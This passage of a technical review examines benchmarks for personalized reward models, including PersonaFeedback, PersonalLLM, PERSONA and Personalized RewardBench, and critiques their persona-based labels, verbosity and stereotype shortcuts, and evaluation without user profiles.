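| Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model | 81.4 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 79.3 | 60.7 |
| INF-ORM, a 70B reward model | 85.2 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 88.1 | 85.2 | 69.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, an 8B reward model | 74.7 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 68.1 |
| ArmoRM, an 8B reward model | 54.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 82.9 | 75.3 | 54.7 |

GPT-4.1 has the highest overall score, 80.0%, and the reasoning models do no better than ordinary chat models. INF-ORM, the best reward model, scores 79.0% and is competitive on the hard pairs. Reward models fall behind mainly on the easy user-specific pairs, where the seven tested scored between 54% and 85%, compared with 87% to 96% for the models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

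A training experiment in the paper's appendix suggests why reward models struggle most with the easy tier. The researchers trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on ordinary helpfulness data. It scored 33.6% on the easy user-specific pairs, far below chance, so it must have been scoring the generic answers higher. They then trained a version with 10,000 additional pairs in which the chosen answer was written with a persona and the rejected one without. It scored 85.9%, slightly above the 70B reward model. On the hard user-specific pairs, the extra data raised accuracy only from 54.7% to 57.1%. Two larger models gained 29 and 17 points on the easy pairs.

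A model this small probably learned to prefer answers with personal details, a single rule that works for every user, rather than to interpret personas with any subtlety. Eldagla and colleagues warned about this shortcut. A benchmark can expose it by pairing an answer tailored to this user with one tailored to somebody else. The medium and hard tiers come closer to this, since both answers there may contain personal details. The extra data helped much less on those tiers, by about 7 points on the medium user-specific pairs and by 2 to 4 on the hard ones.

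Tao and colleagues also ran models in three conditions: with the full persona, with memories retrieved for the question, and with no user information. The full persona gave the best results throughout, while retrieved memories did about as well as no user information. The paper shows these results in a chart without printed values, so the exact size of the gain is unknown. The researchers attribute the weak results from retrieved memories to noise and fragmentation. For instance, when a user from Northeast China asked what to eat after skiing, the system retrieved material about a fat-loss diet but nothing about the user's origin. Another factor may be that the memories are public posts that a language model assigned to the persona. The comparison doesn't include a condition with another persona's profile, so it can't show how much of the gain is specific to the user.

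### Detail as a shortcut

Tao and colleagues tested whether generic quality could explain the labels. They used a reward model that rates answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and counted how often the chosen answer had the higher rating. On easy user-specific pairs, the chosen answer had the higher verbosity rating 84% of the time. Only the largest of the seven reward models scored above that.

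The reason is probably that an answer that works in the user's morning run and favorite café has more in it than one that does not. The annotators' instructions may add to this effect, because they favor answers that draw on several parts of the profile. But in one of the paper's examples, the annotators rejected an answer with so many references to the user's hobbies that it read like a parody. A real person might still be content with an answer that mentions none of those hobbies.

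The shortcut is weaker when word count is held constant. Choosing by verbosity gives the chosen answer in 70% of the medium user-specific pairs and 61% of the hard ones. Choosing by the helpfulness rating does slightly better on the hard pairs, at 65%, while the best model in the comparison reaches 71%. Unless the persona influenced the helpfulness rating, most of the best model's gain over guessing can be achieved without knowing who the user is.

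Two points in the paper seem to count against this. The first is a correlation analysis in which the researchers pooled all the answers, marked each as chosen or not, and found little correlation between that mark and any of the five ratings. They conclude that their labels capture something the ratings miss. But the pooled correlation can be weak even when a rating provides a very strong shortcut for picking the chosen answer within each pair. Suppose that average verbosity varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the chosen answer in every pair scores 0.2 points higher than the rejected one. A model that always picked the more verbose answer would be right 100% of the time, yet the pooled correlation would be only about 0.1, because the differences between questions are much larger than the difference within each pair. The pairwise figures are therefore the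 relevant ones for a pairwise test.

Annotators discarded personas that relied on stereotypes, and the researchers wrote questions from inferred traits instead of complete personas, partly to avoid stereotyped questions. These measures make the users more varied, but they don't directly affect how annotators decide what a user wants, which is where they could rely on stereotypes. In the skiing case, the researchers wanted advice suited to the eating habits of Northeast China. Many people from the region might welcome that, but the researchers inferred one user's preferences from those of a group.

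### PersonalLLM makes users out of reward models

Simulated users make even the annotators unnecessary. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), an early design, represents each user as a set of ten weights, with no age, job or hobbies.

The researchers collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight leading models of the time answer each one. Ten existing reward models then scored every answer. The ten had learned from different data and often disagreed about which of several good answers was best. A simulated user i is a weighted sum of their scores:

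Rⁱ(x, y) = w₁ⁱ RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ⁱ RM₁₀(x, y).

The user chooses whichever of the eight answers has the highest total. The researchers draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add to 1. Its parameter α controls how alike the users are. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so there are in effect only ten kinds of user. When α is large, each user weights the reward models almost equally, so users make nearly the same choices. The experiments use α = 0.05.

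None of the eight answers was written for a particular user, and every user judges the same eight, so a model cannot succeed by spotting a tailored answer. However, these users have no details from which to write a persona, so only their past choices can serve as a profile, which is a drawback for testing persona-conditioned reward models.

Zollo and colleagues first checked whether their users disagree enough. With 1,000 users, one answer won a majority of votes on only about half of the prompts. When they instead used 500 written personas, each inserted into the prompt of a single reward model, one answer won a majority on close to 90%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to persona prompting, because ordinary reward models are poor at using profiles and this one may have largely ignored them. A capable personalized judge might have produced more variety.

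PersonalLLM also compares its simulated population with people, using OpinionQA. For each survey question, it measures the distance between the simulated distribution of answers and that of the US population, and subtracts it from 1. The result was 0.839, higher than for any language model in the original OpinionQA study. This is weak validation. In the paper's main comparison, which covers 16 demographic groups, PersonalLLM scores between 0.81 and 0.84, but OpenAI's ada, a small early model, scores between 0.79 and 0.83. Text-davinci-003, a far more capable model, scores around 0.70. A population evidently scores well if its answers are spread in roughly the right proportions, and the score can't show whether any simulated user resembles a real person.

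The researchers do not claim that one does. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image collection that computer vision researchers used for years to improve their methods. Telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but methods that improved at it also improved at useful tasks.

### PERSONA makes users out of census records

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) described each user in words in *PERSONA*, which is the more common approach. They sampled individual records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey so that traits such as age, income and education would occur in realistic combinations. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent. The researchers added personality scores, values and quirks, and GPT-4 wrote open-ended parts such as lifestyle. The final set has 1,586 personas.

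The questions come from PRISM, filtered to the 3,868 that GPT-4 classified as likely to divide opinion. The researchers paired questions with personas at random because PRISM participants chose their own topics. With the original pairings, a model could learn which groups ask about which topics and guess the answer from the topic.

To create each preference pair, GPT-4 answers a question without seeing the persona, then rewrites its answer to reflect the persona's values. The researchers assume that the persona prefers the rewritten version. Each persona has 200 such pairs, for a total of 317,200.

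The researchers tested the assumption by having GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two answers, and it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time. GPT-4 had also written the first answer and revised it for the persona, so the result shows that the model recognizes its own tailoring. Some of the 96% may also reflect that second drafts tend to be better than first drafts for any reader. Repeating the test on the same pairs with a persona the revision wasn't written for would separate these explanations.

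The researchers recruited 80 participants, showed each one of 20 personas, and asked them to answer ten questions as that persona would. They then compared the majority answer for each persona with GPT-4's. Kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which counts as substantial agreement, so people and GPT-4 evidently interpreted the descriptions similarly. However, the participants were also imitating the personas, and the study included nobody whose own preferences the descriptions were meant to capture.

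Castricato and colleagues also built small personas of three attributes, added a fourth, and measured how much the simulated choices changed. No single attribute dominated, which makes it less likely that the choices reflect a crude stereotype based on one attribute, such as age, but they could still reflect a stereotype based on several.

### The circularity argument

If the persona for the 70-year-old with the photographs on his phone includes his age and little else of relevance, a language model could label the plain-language steps as his preference because it associates old age with trouble using technology. A second model, trained on much the same text, could make the same association and rank the same answer first. The benchmark would count this as a success even though nobody had consulted a 70-year-old.

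Suppose 70% of real people who fit a description prefer the answer that the stereotype predicts, and the benchmark's labels always follow the stereotype. A model that relies on the stereotype would score 100% on the benchmark but be right about only 70% of real people. A model that knew every individual's taste would be right about all of them but score only 70%. The benchmark would rank the less accurate model higher, and training on its labels would make a good model worse.

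This risk depends on where the labels come from, and is greatest when the same model supplies the labels and takes the test. Human annotators have learned about people from a different source, but they too must guess from a description. In Dong and colleagues' study, such guesses matched real people's survey answers only 63% of the time. Agreement among nine annotators makes a guess more consistent, but it doesn't give them more information about the user. Survey researchers have had the same problem, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) lists amplified stereotypes among the known effects of persona prompts.

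The best test of the argument uses simulated copies of real people. In their PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues followed the method of *PERSONA* and similar work. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and written wishes for AI behavior, and had it play that participant in the same experiment. In aggregate, the simulated participants closely matched the real ones, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between the two groups' overall scores for the four models.

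Simulated participants named an individual participant's real favorite 40.1% of the time when they had first read that person's conversations, but only 32.3% of the time when they had to hold their own. The second figure is no better than always naming the most popular model, which would be right in about 33% of cases, judging by the odds that Kirk's team report for the real participants.

The simulated and real participants shared many general tastes, which helps explain the accurate totals. Both favored longer, more specific and more flattering answers, to a similar degree. But when simulated participants held the conversations themselves, the order in which the models were listed biased their rankings. They ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time, while real participants stayed between 23% and 29% for every position. Simulated participants also tended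 to repeat facts from their profiles. Their messages averaged 3.6 on a 10-point scale of such repetition, compared with 1.4 for real people's messages. If a simulated user sticks too closely to its profile, answers that echo the profile may seem to suit it unusually well.

These results concern GPT-4o with a fairly simple prompt, and Kirk and colleagues point to newer simulators that may do better. The results also do not prove that stereotypes caused the errors, since a simulator can misjudge a person's taste for other reasons. Personalization benchmarks need labels that are right for each person, and the results do show that labels can be right in aggregate but wrong about many individuals.

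Others have reached similar conclusions about the method in general. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that invented personas, simulated users and model judges may bias benchmarks or make systems look more capable than they are. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies, including *PERSONA*. Twenty-seven used personas to represent an undifferentiated general population, and 41 did not discuss in the main text whether their personas were representative. Thirty-eight used constructed interactions unlike the ways people normally use language models; few users, for example, introduce themselves with a list of demographic traits.

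In their checklist, Batzner and colleagues ask researchers to define the task and the target population, base personas on real data, justify the interaction, release their data and compare results across social groups. *PERSONA* would do well on some of this because it uses census records and states its US focus. But a set of personas could match the census in every respect and still have the wrong labels for what each persona wants. The checklist doesn't directly cover whether real people who fit a persona would make the choices attributed to it, which is the most important thing to know for a reward-model benchmark.

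Researchers still use simulated users to supply preferences, for training as well as testing. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations for different readers. It learns from preferences supplied by language models that are given a reader profile.

### Why researchers still want users they can specify

The main reply to the circularity argument is that researchers know a simulated user's preferences exactly. When a model fails to predict a real person's choice, the cause could be the model, a thin profile or a participant who wasn't paying attention. With PersonalLLM, researchers can calculate the correct answer. They can also create 10,000 users, have all of them judge the same answers, and repeat the experiment after every change to a method. Zollo and colleagues argue that collecting human feedback that often is impractical, if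 not impossible.

Their own experiments illustrate the control this allows. They gave a chat model up to five answers from a simulated user's history, had it write a new one, and scored that answer with the user's weights. Showing the model the user's favorite answers worked best, but its answers also improved when it saw the user's least favorite answers falsely labeled as favorites. All eight models that wrote the answers in the history were stronger than the chat model, so even disliked answers were useful examples of good writing. Correctly labeling the same answers as disliked helped more, and that extra benefit comes from information about the user. It would be much harder to separate these two effects with real people.

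When simulated users' attributes are known, a benchmark can also test for stereotype matching. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses 72 personas generated by a language model, each with 15 attributes, of which the simulated user reveals only a few. Some personas fit the stereotype of their occupation, some are designed to contradict it, and some are neutral. A model that guesses the unrevealed attributes from stereotypes should do well on the first kind and badly on the second. A language model determined what counts as contradicting a stereotype, so its assumptions still shape the test, but here the researchers use them deliberately to detect stereotyping.

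Another precaution is to exclude the labelling model from the test. For *PowerLens* (2026), a study of personalized power saving on phones, researchers needed the settings that five invented users would prefer in 720 situations. Asking people would have taken about 15 minutes per situation, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 help write the answers. They did not test GPT-5.4 itself, and they left the goal of saving power out of its instructions so that the labels would not favor their system. Excluding the labelling model prevents it from being graded against its own labels, but the tested models may still have learned the same assumptions about students or commuters.

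A method that can't recover the simple, consistent preferences planted in such tests is unlikely to recover real ones from a few noisy clicks. Success is much weaker evidence that a method will work for real users, because their tastes may be fainter or have a different structure. For instance, PersonalLLM's simulated users are all mixtures of the same ten reward models, so a method could learn those ten patterns and then need only a handful of choices to place a new user among them. The method Eldagla and colleagues used recovered planted preferences easily but found no measurable individual preferences in real people's choices.

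### Correcting persona ratings with some human ones

Imperfect persona labels may still be useful if researchers can measure the error and subtract it. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to do this for averages and other summaries of many ratings. Suppose a company wants to know how helpful its users would find a chatbot on average. It has ratings from crowd workers, who are younger than its users, saw different conversations and sometimes dropped out. It can also use a language model to simulate raters of any description, but those ratings may be inaccurate.

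The method starts by training a statistical model, μ̂, to predict a human rating from the rater's characteristics, the conversation and the persona rating. It also estimates a weight, α̂, for each human rating. Ratings from people and conversations that are common among the company's users but rare in the sample get large weights. The estimate of the average is

θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ μ̂ᵢ + (1/N_s) Σ α̂ⱼ (Yⱼ − μ̂ⱼ).

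The first sum, over the N_t cases from the company's users, gives the average predicted rating. The second sum, over the N_s cases in the crowd workers' sample, uses the actual ratings Y to measure how far off the predictions are. Cases in which the worker dropped out get a weight of zero. If the predictions average 70 out of 100 and are 6 points too high after weighting, the estimate is 64.

A doubly robust estimate remains accurate when either the predictions or the weights are wrong, as long as the other is right. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of case, their errors cancel out in the second sum, whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second sum removes any bias in the predictions. Both can be somewhat wrong, provided that the product of their errors shrinks quickly enough as the data grow. Persona ratings help by making the predictions more accurate,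 but the method does not require the ratings to be good.

Guerdan and colleagues tested it at many levels of sampling bias and persona quality. The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average, which should be about 95%.

| Method | Fully synthetic data | Based on PRISM | Based on DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the persona ratings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the available human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
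| RePPI, the best earlier way to combine them | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust estimate | 100% | 93% | 86% |

In the PRISM part of the test, GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings, and the researchers made persona ratings by adding errors to them. Simply averaging the persona ratings missed the true average by 10 points out of 100, while the doubly robust estimate missed it by about half a point. DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, has real human raters. When language models played those raters, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini.

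The method assumes that crowd workers and company users with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same conversation alike. If the two groups differ in some way that nobody recorded, the correction can fail.

The method also needs some first-person labels, and it corrects only summaries of many ratings, such as their average, spread or median, for everyone or for a chosen group. The correction works because a typical error can be estimated from the errors across many raters, but the error for one user and one pair of answers cannot be computed without asking that user. Benchmark makers could still use the method by scoring a reward model on a large set of persona labels, asking real people who fit the personas to judge a sample of the same pairs, and correcting the accuracy accordingly. They could also correct the conditioning gain and the user-specific gain, since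 both are differences between averages. They still would not know which labels outside the sample were wrong, and a reward model trained on the full set would learn from those mistakes too.

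## Response pairs written to meet or violate one user's requirements

People who ask for advice online often explain what they need from the answer. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from such explanations instead of guesses about invented users. (It is different from PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan's team filtered from recorded choices.) For each question, a language model wrote one answer that meets the asker's requirements and another that avoids meeting them. The instructions given to the model determine the label, so nobody has to predict which answer the asker would pick.

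### Requirements from the hidden half of a post

Personalized RewardBench takes its questions, requirements and user histories from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a benchmark for models that write answers. They originally come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where each post has a title, usually phrased as a question, and a body explaining the asker's situation. *LaMP-QA* gives the model only the title, which averages 10 to 13 words. The requirements come from the body, which is about 145 to 170 words long and hidden from the model. The asker's earlier posts serve as the user profile, and the average asker in the test set has more than a hundred of them.

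Salemi and Zamani used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to remove factual questions that have the same answer for everyone, and then posts whose body doesn't specify what a good answer should cover. They used the same model to extract about five rubric aspects for each remaining question. These are written requirements that a good answer for the user should meet. Two annotators checked the aspects for 100 questions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average.

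The top rating means that the list contains all the important needs mentioned in the post. The 4.9 therefore shows that the extraction missed little, but it doesn't measure whether the post mentions everything the asker cares about. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that people may leave needs out or not know what they want from an answer.

Askers on StackExchange can also mark one reply as accepted. Salemi and Zamani decided against using this as a first-person label because an asker sees only the few replies that others wrote. Later work has kept their approach. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) uses newer models to extract the aspects and rate the answers, again without showing the rater the accepted reply.

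A language model scores an answer by giving it 0, 1 or 2 for each aspect, and the average is rescaled to between 0 and 1. Salemi and Zamani tested three answer-writing models with no profile, with ten posts from a random user, and with ten of the asker's own posts. In a fourth condition, a separately trained planner model predicted the rubric aspects from the question and the asker's posts, and the answer-writing model received these predictions along with the posts. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100.

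| Model | No profile | Random user's posts | Asker's posts | Asker's posts and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 32.7 | 28.1 | 40.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 41.6 | 34.7 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 37.4 | 47.1 | 53.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini, answers scored almost 10 points higher with the asker's own posts than with a stranger's, but only 0.3 points higher than with no profile. Nearly all of the difference is therefore due to the stranger's posts making the answers worse. This is unsurprising, since a random user may never have written about anything related to the question. A stranger with posts on the same subject would be a fairer comparison.

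The paper reports improvements of up to 39% over no personalization and up to 62% over a mismatched profile. Both figures compare Gemma with the planner to Gemma without it. When both sides of the comparison use the same method, Gemma improves by 22% and 42%, and the other two models improve less.

The planner raised all three models' scores by 2 to 6 points over using the asker's posts alone. Its training data included thousands of questions with their aspects, so part of the gain may come from general patterns in what people on these forums want. The posts also matter, because scores rose as the researchers increased the number of posts from zero to ten.

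### How the pairs are written and checked

Ma and colleagues turn each LaMP-QA test question into a preference pair as follows.

1. A search program finds the ten earlier posts by the asker that are closest to the question.
2. A language model receives the question, these posts and the rubric aspects. It writes a personal answer of at most 100 words that covers the aspects. This is the chosen answer.
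3. The model receives the same question, posts and aspects again, but this time the prompt describes the aspects as things the user does not expect to see. The model writes an answer that avoids them, which becomes the rejected answer.
4. Annotators rate every answer from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the rubric aspects. They write a critique of any answer they find unsatisfactory.
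5. The model rewrites those answers using the critiques.

Five annotators divided the work. The first round of rewriting changed 156 pairs and the second changed 26. A final human checker then approved all the pairs. The finished benchmark has 2,830 pairs: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture.

Both prompts ask for an answer that draws on the asker's history, so both answers contain personal details about the same person. This closes the loophole in the easy pairs of *PersonaFeedback*.

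However, each user contributes only one question. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that LaMP-QA users have a history but no recorded preferences between answers. Methods that learn a person's taste from past choices therefore have no data to learn from, so Ma's team had to adapt them before testing.

The labels are only partly first-person, because a real asker wrote the requirements but never saw either answer. The requirements are better evidence than an annotator's idea of what a retired nurse might like, but someone may list five needs in a post and still prefer a reply that deals with one of them very well. The accepted replies could provide a partial check, because if the rubric aspects capture what askers value, accepted replies should cover more of them than the other replies to the same post.

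### A bored doctoral student

One pair in the paper's appendix concerns a student who asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" Earlier posts reveal a loss of interest in the research, a wish to bring in computing, and a habit of turning to the supervisor for guidance. The rubric aspects for this question are:

- how the supervisor's guidance affects motivation
- a comparison of the proposed methodologies
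- communication with the supervisor
- a middle ground or alternative approach
- the effect on productivity and data collection

The chosen answer recommends that the student talk openly with the supervisor and propose a solution, such as a methodology based on the newest of the project's three disciplines. The rejected answer attributes the boredom to stale material and suggests moving the research toward that same discipline or toward computing. Both answers refer to the student's history and repeat the student's worry that the research is "fluffy."

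The rejected answer is thoughtful, but it never addresses the student's question of whether to tell the supervisor. The instructions steered the model away from that question by listing "communication with the supervisor" as an aspect to avoid. A reader who knows nothing about this student could pick the better answer from the title alone.

Other aspects in the list do depend on the individual, since nobody could guess from the title that the student was weighing several methodologies or thinking about data collection. But these are facts about the student's situation, not tastes. LaMP-QA defines its aspects as the information a person needs from the answer to one question, so predicting them is a different skill from learning that they like short answers or dislike jargon.

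The post also contained the missing facts, so a chatbot that received all of it would not have to guess them. The design makes more sense as a model of people who type a dozen words into a chatbot and leave out the background, with the hidden body of the post showing what they might have added.

### The headline scores leave out the user

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for some of the off-the-shelf models that Ma and colleagues tested, all from early 2026 or before.

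| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| R3, a 14B generative reward model | 66.9 | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| InternLM2, a 7B scalar reward model | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Skywork-Reward, an 8B scalar reward model | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
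| InternLM2, 1.8B | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |

The models received only the question and the two answers, not the user profile, so the table reports their accuracy without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues left out the histories, which standard reward models are not trained to read, to treat every model alike. This is a reasonable way to get a baseline, but it does not test whether the models can personalize. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the highest score in the table, 75.94%, as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization.

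If the two answers in each pair differed only in how well they suit one individual, a model without the profile should score about 50%. With a score of 75.94%, the model identified the chosen answer in about three-quarters of the lifestyle pairs from the question and answers alone. A model near the top of this table is good at recognizing what most askers would want, but its rank doesn't show how well it would use a profile.

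The role of the user profile is easy to overlook when other papers use Personalized RewardBench. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes each of the benchmark's examples as a prompt, two candidate responses and an annotated preference, with no mention of a user profile. It describes RM-Bench, a benchmark for general quality, in the same way. Without the profile, Personalized RewardBench also tests general quality, using pairs whose differences are unusually subtle.

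The order of the answers may also have lowered the generative models' scores. Ma and colleagues shuffled the order at random, which keeps a bias toward the first answer from helping or hurting on average but leaves the result to chance whenever the order decides the verdict. When Salemi and Zamani used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to compare LaMP-QA answers, reversing the order changed its verdict in 78% of cases. A gap of a few points between a scalar and a generative model may therefore be unrelated to how well they judge what the asker needs.

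### What happens when the profile goes in

When Ma and colleagues gave the off-the-shelf models the ten earlier posts as raw text, accuracy fell below the level without a profile. Besides the unfamiliar format, the amount of text probably contributes. If earlier posts are about as long as the ones in the test, ten of them total about 1,500 words, and they come before two answers of at most 100 words each. Most of that text will have no bearing on the choice between the answers.

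When the researchers used a planner like the one in LaMP-QA, accuracy returned to the level reached without a profile and often exceeded it. They trained the planner on LaMP-QA data to read the question and the posts and list the rubric aspects it expects. The reward model then receives this short list instead of the posts. The paper's chart of these results has no printed values, so the sizes of the drop and the recovery are hard to state.

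A list of predicted requirements is clearly a better input for these models than the user's old posts. It is less clear whether the improvement comes from the user's history. A planner can predict from the title alone that someone who asks about telling a supervisor will want advice on communication. Running the planner with only the question would show how much of the benefit comes from the posts, and running it with another asker's posts would show how much is specific to the user.

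The other remedy is to train reward models with user information from the start. Ma's team did this with the Chatbot Arena choices from Ryan's collection. Those users have no profiles, so a small language model wrote a persona for each user based on the questions they had asked. The team compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with three personalization methods (GPO, VPL and PAL). The table gives the average percentage accuracy across the three subject areas for Llama models of two sizes.

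| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 66.7 | 70.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

Adding the persona raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, by between 0.7 and 5.5 points, and lowered it by 5.9 in the other. Some of the small gains could be luck. If the persona changed the outcome for a fifth of the 2,830 pairs, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.5 points. Gains of 4 or 5 points are too large to be luck, but the benefit is not reliable, because PAL gained over 5 points at one size and lost nearly 6 at the other. The best result with a persona, 70.5%, is below the 74.6% that Gemini-3-Flash averages with no user information.

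According to the appendix, the Bradley–Terry model still received some "profile-style user context" in the "no persona" condition, and the persona was added to that context. For this method, the difference between the columns therefore measures the gain from adding a summary, not the gain over a model with no user information. The table also has no run with another user's persona, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on using the right user's persona.

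The paper also reports results for SynthesizeMe, the persona-writing method from Ryan's team, and they match the Bradley–Terry results to the last decimal at both sizes. The appendix describes the two set-ups almost identically, as one reward model with or without the persona. This is not the full SynthesizeMe method, which tests its guesses about a user against that user's other choices and so needs more than one question per person. The paper's main table gives the 8B versions of these two models average scores of about 59% and 60%, lower than the 65% the appendix gives without a persona. The other three methods have the same scores in both places.

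### Do the answers differ only in personal fit?

Ma and colleagues say that both answers in a pair are equally good by general standards and differ only in how well they suit the user, but their human ratings support a weaker claim. The table shows the average ratings, out of 5, for chosen and rejected answers.

| Rating | Arts: chosen / rejected | Lifestyle: chosen / rejected | Society: chosen / rejected |
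|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Fit with the rubric aspects | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The chosen and rejected answers differ by far the most in fit, by about 3.4 points, so the instructions to meet or avoid the aspects clearly worked. But the chosen answers also score higher on every general measure in every subject area, by 0.27 to 0.67 points. It is fair to call the rejected answers good, since they average between 4.30 and 4.72, but they are not as good as the chosen ones, which average between 4.89 and 4.99.

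A half-point difference in average ratings can be enough to identify the chosen answer in most pairs. In the society pairs, the average helpfulness rating is 4.97 for chosen answers and 4.30 for rejected ones. If every rating was either 4 or 5, picking the more helpful answer and tossing a coin for ties would be right 83.5% of the time. If every rating was either 3 or 5, the same averages would give about 67%. The profile-free models score from 56% to 76% on these pairs, so general helpfulness could account for most or all of their success.

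The ratings may exaggerate the difference in quality. The same annotator scored an answer on all four measures, and may have marked it down for helpfulness too after noticing that it ignored everything the asker wanted. The factuality ratings suggest this, because rejected answers scored about 0.3 to 0.4 lower even though leaving out a requirement does not make an answer false. But an answer that has to avoid the main subject of the question is less helpful, as the student's case shows.

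A model could also use style to pick the right answer without any information about the user. Classifiers that used only stylistic features identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time, which is well above guessing and similar to the accuracy of several of the reward models. Those reward models may not rely on style, because the classifiers could learn from labelled pairs which style goes with the chosen answers, while off-the-shelf reward models were not trained on such pairs. But a reward model trained on pairs written in the same way could learn to use style too.

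Ma and colleagues answer these doubts in two ways. They retested the models on paraphrased answers and conclude that the pairs contain no stylistic shortcut that models could exploit. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the content, so the test is a sensible check on the influence of phrasing. It doesn't address the difference in general quality, because an answer that misses the question still misses it when paraphrased. The accuracies on the original answers in this test also don't match the main results. Skywork's 8B model scores 62.0% before paraphrasing, compared with an average of 68.5% in the main table. The set-up or the selection of pairs must have differed, so the paraphrase results are best compared only with one another.

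Their other reply, that individual requirements overlap with what most people value, is more persuasive. Human preferences do overlap in this way, and a benchmark that removed all of the overlap would be unrealistic. But this does not support the claim that the answers differ only in personal fit, because a model can still succeed without the profile.

The problem would be smaller if the rejected answer met the requirements of another user who asked a similar question, instead of avoiding the first user's requirements.

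### From 75% to 98%

To find out how high a score could go, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the true rubric aspects along with the question, the user's posts and the two answers. It chose correctly for 97.78% of the arts pairs, 99.09% of the lifestyle pairs and 98.60% of the society pairs. That comes to about 41 mistakes in the whole benchmark, compared with about 713 when the same model has neither the posts nor the aspects.

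The main text also names Gemini-3-Flash as the writer of the answers, although an appendix credits "benchmark generation" to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. If Gemini wrote them, the same model produced the pairs, scored highest on them and set the upper limit. A preference for its own writing would not raise its score, because it would have written both answers in each pair. But it might recognize which answer it had been instructed to write without the obvious points. This could explain part of its lead over the other models, which averages about 4 points.

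When a reward model is given the aspects, the task is also close to checking an answer against the instructions that produced it, since one answer was written to cover about five listed points and the other to avoid them. Ordinary pairs of answers are much harder to tell apart by the aspects they cover. When Salemi and Zamani compared a model's answers written with and without a planner, scoring by the true aspects picked the same answer as human annotators in 73% of cases. The annotators had read the asker's full post, and some disagreement is inevitable when two answers are nearly equal. Still, a reward model that knew every requirement would probably score far below 98% on the answers that a chatbot normally produces.

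Gemini-3-Flash almost always applies a user's requirements once it has them, so the gap between roughly 75% and 98% mostly reflects how hard it is to know the requirements. In the headline table, the models could infer them only from a title of about a dozen words. Ma and colleagues see the gap as a sign that current models cannot infer and apply what a particular user wants, but their own result largely rules out difficulty applying it, at least for Gemini-3-Flash.

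The student's old posts show a habit of consulting the supervisor, and a model might predict one or two of the five aspects from that. Old posts are less likely to reveal a methodological choice that has only just come up, which the student explained in the hidden body. The realistic ceiling for a personalized reward model is therefore below 98%, possibly well below. Researchers could estimate it by showing people the title, the ten earlier posts and the two answers, and counting how often they pick the right answer.

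## Stated preferences compared with preferences that must be inferred

A reward model has to predict which reply a user would prefer, and the difficulty depends on the information it has about that user. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how the shingles vaccine works and get two replies, one that explains it in three plain sentences and another that takes a page and uses terms such as "adjuvant" and "T-cell response."

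If a profile states a preference, such as "short answers, no jargon," the reward model only has to compare the replies for length and vocabulary. If the profile is "a 45-year-old nurse," the model has to infer her preference. Nurses understand medical terms, which favors a longer, more technical reply, but she may be on a ten-minute break and want a brief one. A list of ten past questions provides more evidence. Several requests for help with patient leaflets would suggest that she wants wording she can pass on to patients, although the questions alone don't show which answers she liked.

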